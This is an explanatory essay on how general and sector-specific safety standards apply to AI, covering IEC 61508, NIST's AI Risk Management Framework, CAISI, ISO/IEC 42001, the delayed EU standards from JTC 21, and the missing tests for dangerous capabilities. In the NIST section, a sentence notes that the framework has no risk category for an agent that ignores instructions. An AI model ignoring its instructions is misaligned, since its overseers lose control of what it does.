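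### One safety standard for every industry

IEC 61508 is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on an electronic system working correctly. One such system is the sensor and valve that keep a chemical tank from bursting. The International Electrotechnical Commission completed the first edition in 2000 and revised it in 2010.

The standard sets out a 16-phase safety life cycle, which starts with the concept and a hazard analysis and ends when the owner takes the equipment out of service. It also defines four safety integrity levels (SILs) for how dependable a safety system must be.

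Suppose the pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the company will accept a burst no more than once in 20,000 years. The shutoff system must cut the risk by a factor of 2,000, so it may fail at most once in 2,000 emergencies. EE World's *What's the difference between IEC 61508 and 61511 and ISO 26262* lists factors between 1,000 and 10,000 as SIL 3.

This arithmetic works for random failures, such as a worn valve, because engineers can measure how often valves wear out. A software mistake is a systematic fault, which recurs whenever the same conditions do. itemis' *IEC 61508* explains that the standard handles systematic faults through careful procedures and checking instead of probabilities. Many of an AI model's mistakes are closer to systematic faults, so nobody can simply look up a SIL for a model.

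### What the sector versions changed

| Industry | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | ISO 26262 | Its own levels, A to D, which depend partly on whether the driver could still avoid an accident |
| Process plants | IEC 61511 | Plants can use a device's record in earlier service as evidence |
| Railways | EN 50126, EN 50128 and EN 50129 | Separate standards for the whole system, its software and its signalling electronics |

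These changes reflect how each industry works. A driver can often brake when a system fails, while a chemical plant may have decades of records on the same type of valve. The shared base also saves effort. Intertek's *A closer look at IEC 61508* (2026) notes that engineers who know the general standard can adapt quickly to a sector version because the life cycle and the ideas about failure stay the same.

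The drawbacks of sector versions are delay and divergence. The car version appeared in 2011, eleven years after the first edition of the general standard was completed, and it left out vehicles over 3.5 tonnes until 2018. Safety scales also differ between sectors. Medical software has three levels and aviation software five, according to EE World, and level C in the car standard has no exact equivalent among the SILs. A company that sells the same chip to carmakers and factories may have to justify the chip's safety twice.

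A gap in the general standard can also spread to every sector version. *IEC 51508 Compared to Typical Automotive Practices* points out that IEC 61508 does not cover systems that work exactly as their makers intended and are still dangerous. For example, a car's camera can mistake a white truck for the sky when nothing is broken. The car industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for such cases. They are much more common with AI, whose mistakes usually don't come from a broken part.

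### NIST's framework and its twelve risks

NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under the framework's four functions, an organization governs its use of AI by assigning responsibility, maps the risks of a system in its setting, measures them, and manages the ones that matter most.

A profile adapts the framework to a particular purpose. NIST expected some profiles to cover a single use, and gave hiring and fair housing as examples. Its best-known profile, published in July 2024, instead covers generative AI in every sector. It lists twelve risks:

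- Information or capabilities that help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Confabulation, meaning false statements that a model presents confidently.
- Dangerous, violent or hateful content.
- Loss of data privacy.
- Environmental impacts.
- Harmful bias and homogenization.
- Human-AI configuration, which includes relying too much on a system or becoming emotionally attached to it.
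- Damage to information integrity, such as large-scale disinformation.
- Weaker information security, including easier cyberattacks.
- Violations of intellectual property.
- Obscene, degrading or abusive content.
- Value chain and component integration, meaning faults that enter through other companies' data or software.

This list is much broader than CAISI's or the four risks in the EU's code of practice. It includes attachment to chatbots and homogenization, which is closely related to the monoculture problem in hiring. But loss of control has no entry of its own, so an agent that ignores instructions is hard to classify. The profile suggests more than 200 actions but sets no minimum score for a model.

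A central list is also easy to change for political reasons. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework.

### CAISI's work on agents

In February 2026 NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which CAISI leads alongside its testing work. The initiative supports open-source protocols for agents, research on agent security and identity, and industry-led standards and American leadership in international standards bodies. CAISI asked the public to comment by March 9 on threats to agents and ways to assess them. The questions also covered monitoring, logging and incident response, according to Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* (2026).

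CAISI also planned online sessions starting in April with people in health care, finance and education, but it is unclear whether they took place. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* said that staff were still reviewing applicants' submissions. GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up* (2026) reported that in May a CAISI official described the center's work with the three sectors as a continuing project.

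The sessions were meant to find out what stops these sectors from using agents. A hospital might say it cannot tell which agent is safe enough, which would help someone writing a test. But a session about adoption is less likely to attract the people who investigate harm to patients, and a sector version of an agent standard would need their knowledge most.

### ISO/IEC 42001 certifies the organization

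ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI inside an organization. A company that wants a certificate has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. An outside auditor then checks that it does these things.

The standard works in any sector because it contains little about any particular system. A bank or a toy maker can earn the certificate. A developer whose model is dangerous can also earn it, because the auditor examines the company's procedures and does not test the model.

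The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for meeting the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system, partly because the two texts define "risk" differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which may be uncertainty about the company's own goals. The Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects older applicants without costing its maker any money could therefore be a small risk under ISO's definition and a serious one under the Act's.

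### JTC 21 and the late European standards

The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk applications in general terms and relies on standards for the detail. Two private European standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, formed Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write AI standards. The Commission sent them a formal request in 2023 and a revised one in 2025. Once the Commission approves a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act.

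The 2023 request covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21's *Status of JTC 21 Activities in Response of the Standardization Request* (2024) describes a plan much like that of IEC 61508. General standards would set the terms and methods, and sector standards would add only what was specific to their field. The committee's leaders hoped to finish in two years instead of the usual three to five.

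The standards were delayed. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes this to the complexity of the work, the need for an unusually large and diverse committee to agree, and requirements that no existing international standard covered. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials and researchers reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

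CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes emergency measures that the two organizations adopted that October. A small group would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in its public consultation, the organizations would skip the final vote and save the comments for the next edition. This saves time, but the first edition could contain faults that someone has already pointed out.

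The draft cybersecurity standard went to consultation in May 2026, more than eight months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. In July, the standards on risk management, bias and data quality were still drafts, and EU legislators had already postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, partly because the standards were late. The first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management, gained legal effect on October 14, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026)).

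The process has also drawn complaints about secrecy. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, told the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the committee. The Commission replied that in a survey of JTC 21, more than half of the experts came from civil society, public bodies or universities, or were independent. But it could not say who employed each expert, because the committee's records list only the national standards body that appointed them. Consultants do not have to reveal their clients, so an "independent" expert may have corporate clients. On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission.

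### Device and machine makers against double rules

In functional safety, the car and process industries adapted an existing general standard. Medical device makers had their own standards long before JTC 21 existed and did not want to rebuild them around its work. MedTech Europe's *Medical technology industry perspective on the final AI Act* (2024) gave the example of risk management, where a manufacturer already follows a medical standard and might also have to follow a general AI standard that could conflict with it.

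BVMed, a German association of device makers, called for a "sector-first" approach in *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026). It supported a December 2025 Commission proposal to remove medical devices from most of the AI Act and let the Commission add AI requirements to the device rules instead. Machinery makers also complained of "double regulation", as reported in plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. They won a similar exemption in July 2026.

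Doctors, hospitals, hospital pharmacists and consumer groups opposed the medical proposal in an open letter, *The AI Act must keep regulating AI-embedded medical devices* (CPME, 2026). They argued that the device rules were not designed for AI and lacked some of the Act's protections, such as a safeguard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. They also pointed out that the Act already lets a manufacturer prepare one set of technical documents for both laws, and that the same authorities enforce both.

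The letter addresses the complaint about paperwork fairly well, but not the complaint about standards. Two risk management standards can conflict even if a company files the results together. A joint standard would solve this if the committees could agree on one.

The dispute also complicates the case for leaving AI to each sector's experts, because the health sector was divided. Device makers wanted the device rules to govern, while organizations whose members use the devices on patients wanted the general law to apply as well. The European Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

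### Robustness, from the general text to the hospital

A system is robust if it keeps working properly when its inputs are imperfect. The AI Act requires every high-risk application to be robust, and the international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 gives general ways to assess robustness in neural networks. A formal method tries to prove that no input change below a certain size can alter the system's answer, while a statistical method makes many small changes to the input and measures how often the answer changes.

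Suppose a company tests two AI models on 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of which show a collapsed lung. It then blurs the images slightly, as if the patients had moved, and tests the models again.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that changed | 20 of 1,000 | 20 of 1,000 |
| Collapsed lungs found in clear images | 95 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Collapsed lungs found in blurred images | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
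| New false alarms | 5 | 20 |

A general test that counts only changed answers would score both models at 98%. A hospital would much prefer Model B, because a radiologist can dismiss its 20 false alarms, while a patient whose collapsed lung is missed could die.

The medical rules add requirements that the general test lacks. Under ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer must consider both the severity and the likelihood of each harm. It would also have to choose realistic disturbances, such as movement or an older scanner. European law requires clinical evidence that such a device is safe and benefits patients. These requirements don't change the mathematics of the general method, so the medical sector doesn't need to invent its own method.

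### No standard test for a dangerous capability

No such division of labor exists yet for dangerous capabilities. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government summary from July, lists the major published international and European AI standards. None of them specifies how to test whether a general-purpose model can help someone make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. JTC 21 is not writing such a standard, because the Commission's 2025 request concerns high-risk applications. The EU's code of practice requires developers to evaluate such capabilities but leaves them to choose the tests.

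The nearest international project is ISO/IEC 42119, a series of AI testing standards that was still under development in July and includes planned work on red-teaming. In the United States, CAISI's predecessor drafted guidelines in 2024 and 2025 on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. The guidelines are voluntary and do not specify a test that two laboratories could run to compare results.

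Benchmarks do not fill the gap either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer admitting that few public benchmarks directly measure frontier risks, so developers may have to adapt or combine existing ones.

Even the reporting of results varies. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) found that many developers do not properly explain in their reports how they ran their tests or how the results affected their judgment of a model. It proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests. Missing details, such as the number of attempts allowed, can greatly change a result. A model that solves a task on one attempt in five has about an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, if each attempt is independent. Two developers could therefore report 20% and 89% for equally capable models.

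If a full standard published its questions about pathogens, developers could train their models on the answers, and the questions might help an attacker. It would be better for the standard to specify the procedure, such as how many attempts a model gets and which tools it may use, and for institutes like AISI and CAISI to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly.

### Are standards too slow for frontier models?

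NIST took two years to write its framework, and ChatGPT came out two months before the framework was published. A critic named Phipps, quoted by longform.social, said agents were outpacing standards in the same way. He argued that standards follow dominance rather than create it, and he mocked an initiative whose first concrete product was a listening session.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks become about 34 times longer in two years and about 200 times longer in three. A standard that specified a particular test in the first year would probably be useless by the time companies had to follow it, and a hospital or banking version would come even later.

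The quick success of Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a way of connecting AI systems to tools and data, is weak evidence that developers would agree on a shared safety test as quickly. Anthropic published the protocol in November 2024, and by February 2026 participants in a panel discussion were presenting it as a universal standard (Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). But every company gains when its products can connect to others, while a shared safety test could delay a company's own release.

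Some parts of a standard go out of date slowly. IEC 61508 has stayed in use through several generations of computer chips because it specifies how to analyze a hazard and how dependable the protection must be, rather than which chip to use. An AI standard could likewise keep the rules for running and reporting a test fixed while an institute updates the tasks every few months.

Incident reports are another good candidate for a general standard. ISO/IEC 25870, still under development in July, would define the data that a report of an AI incident should contain. A central body would need a common form to pool reports from different sectors, and the form would not need rewriting each time a more capable model appeared.
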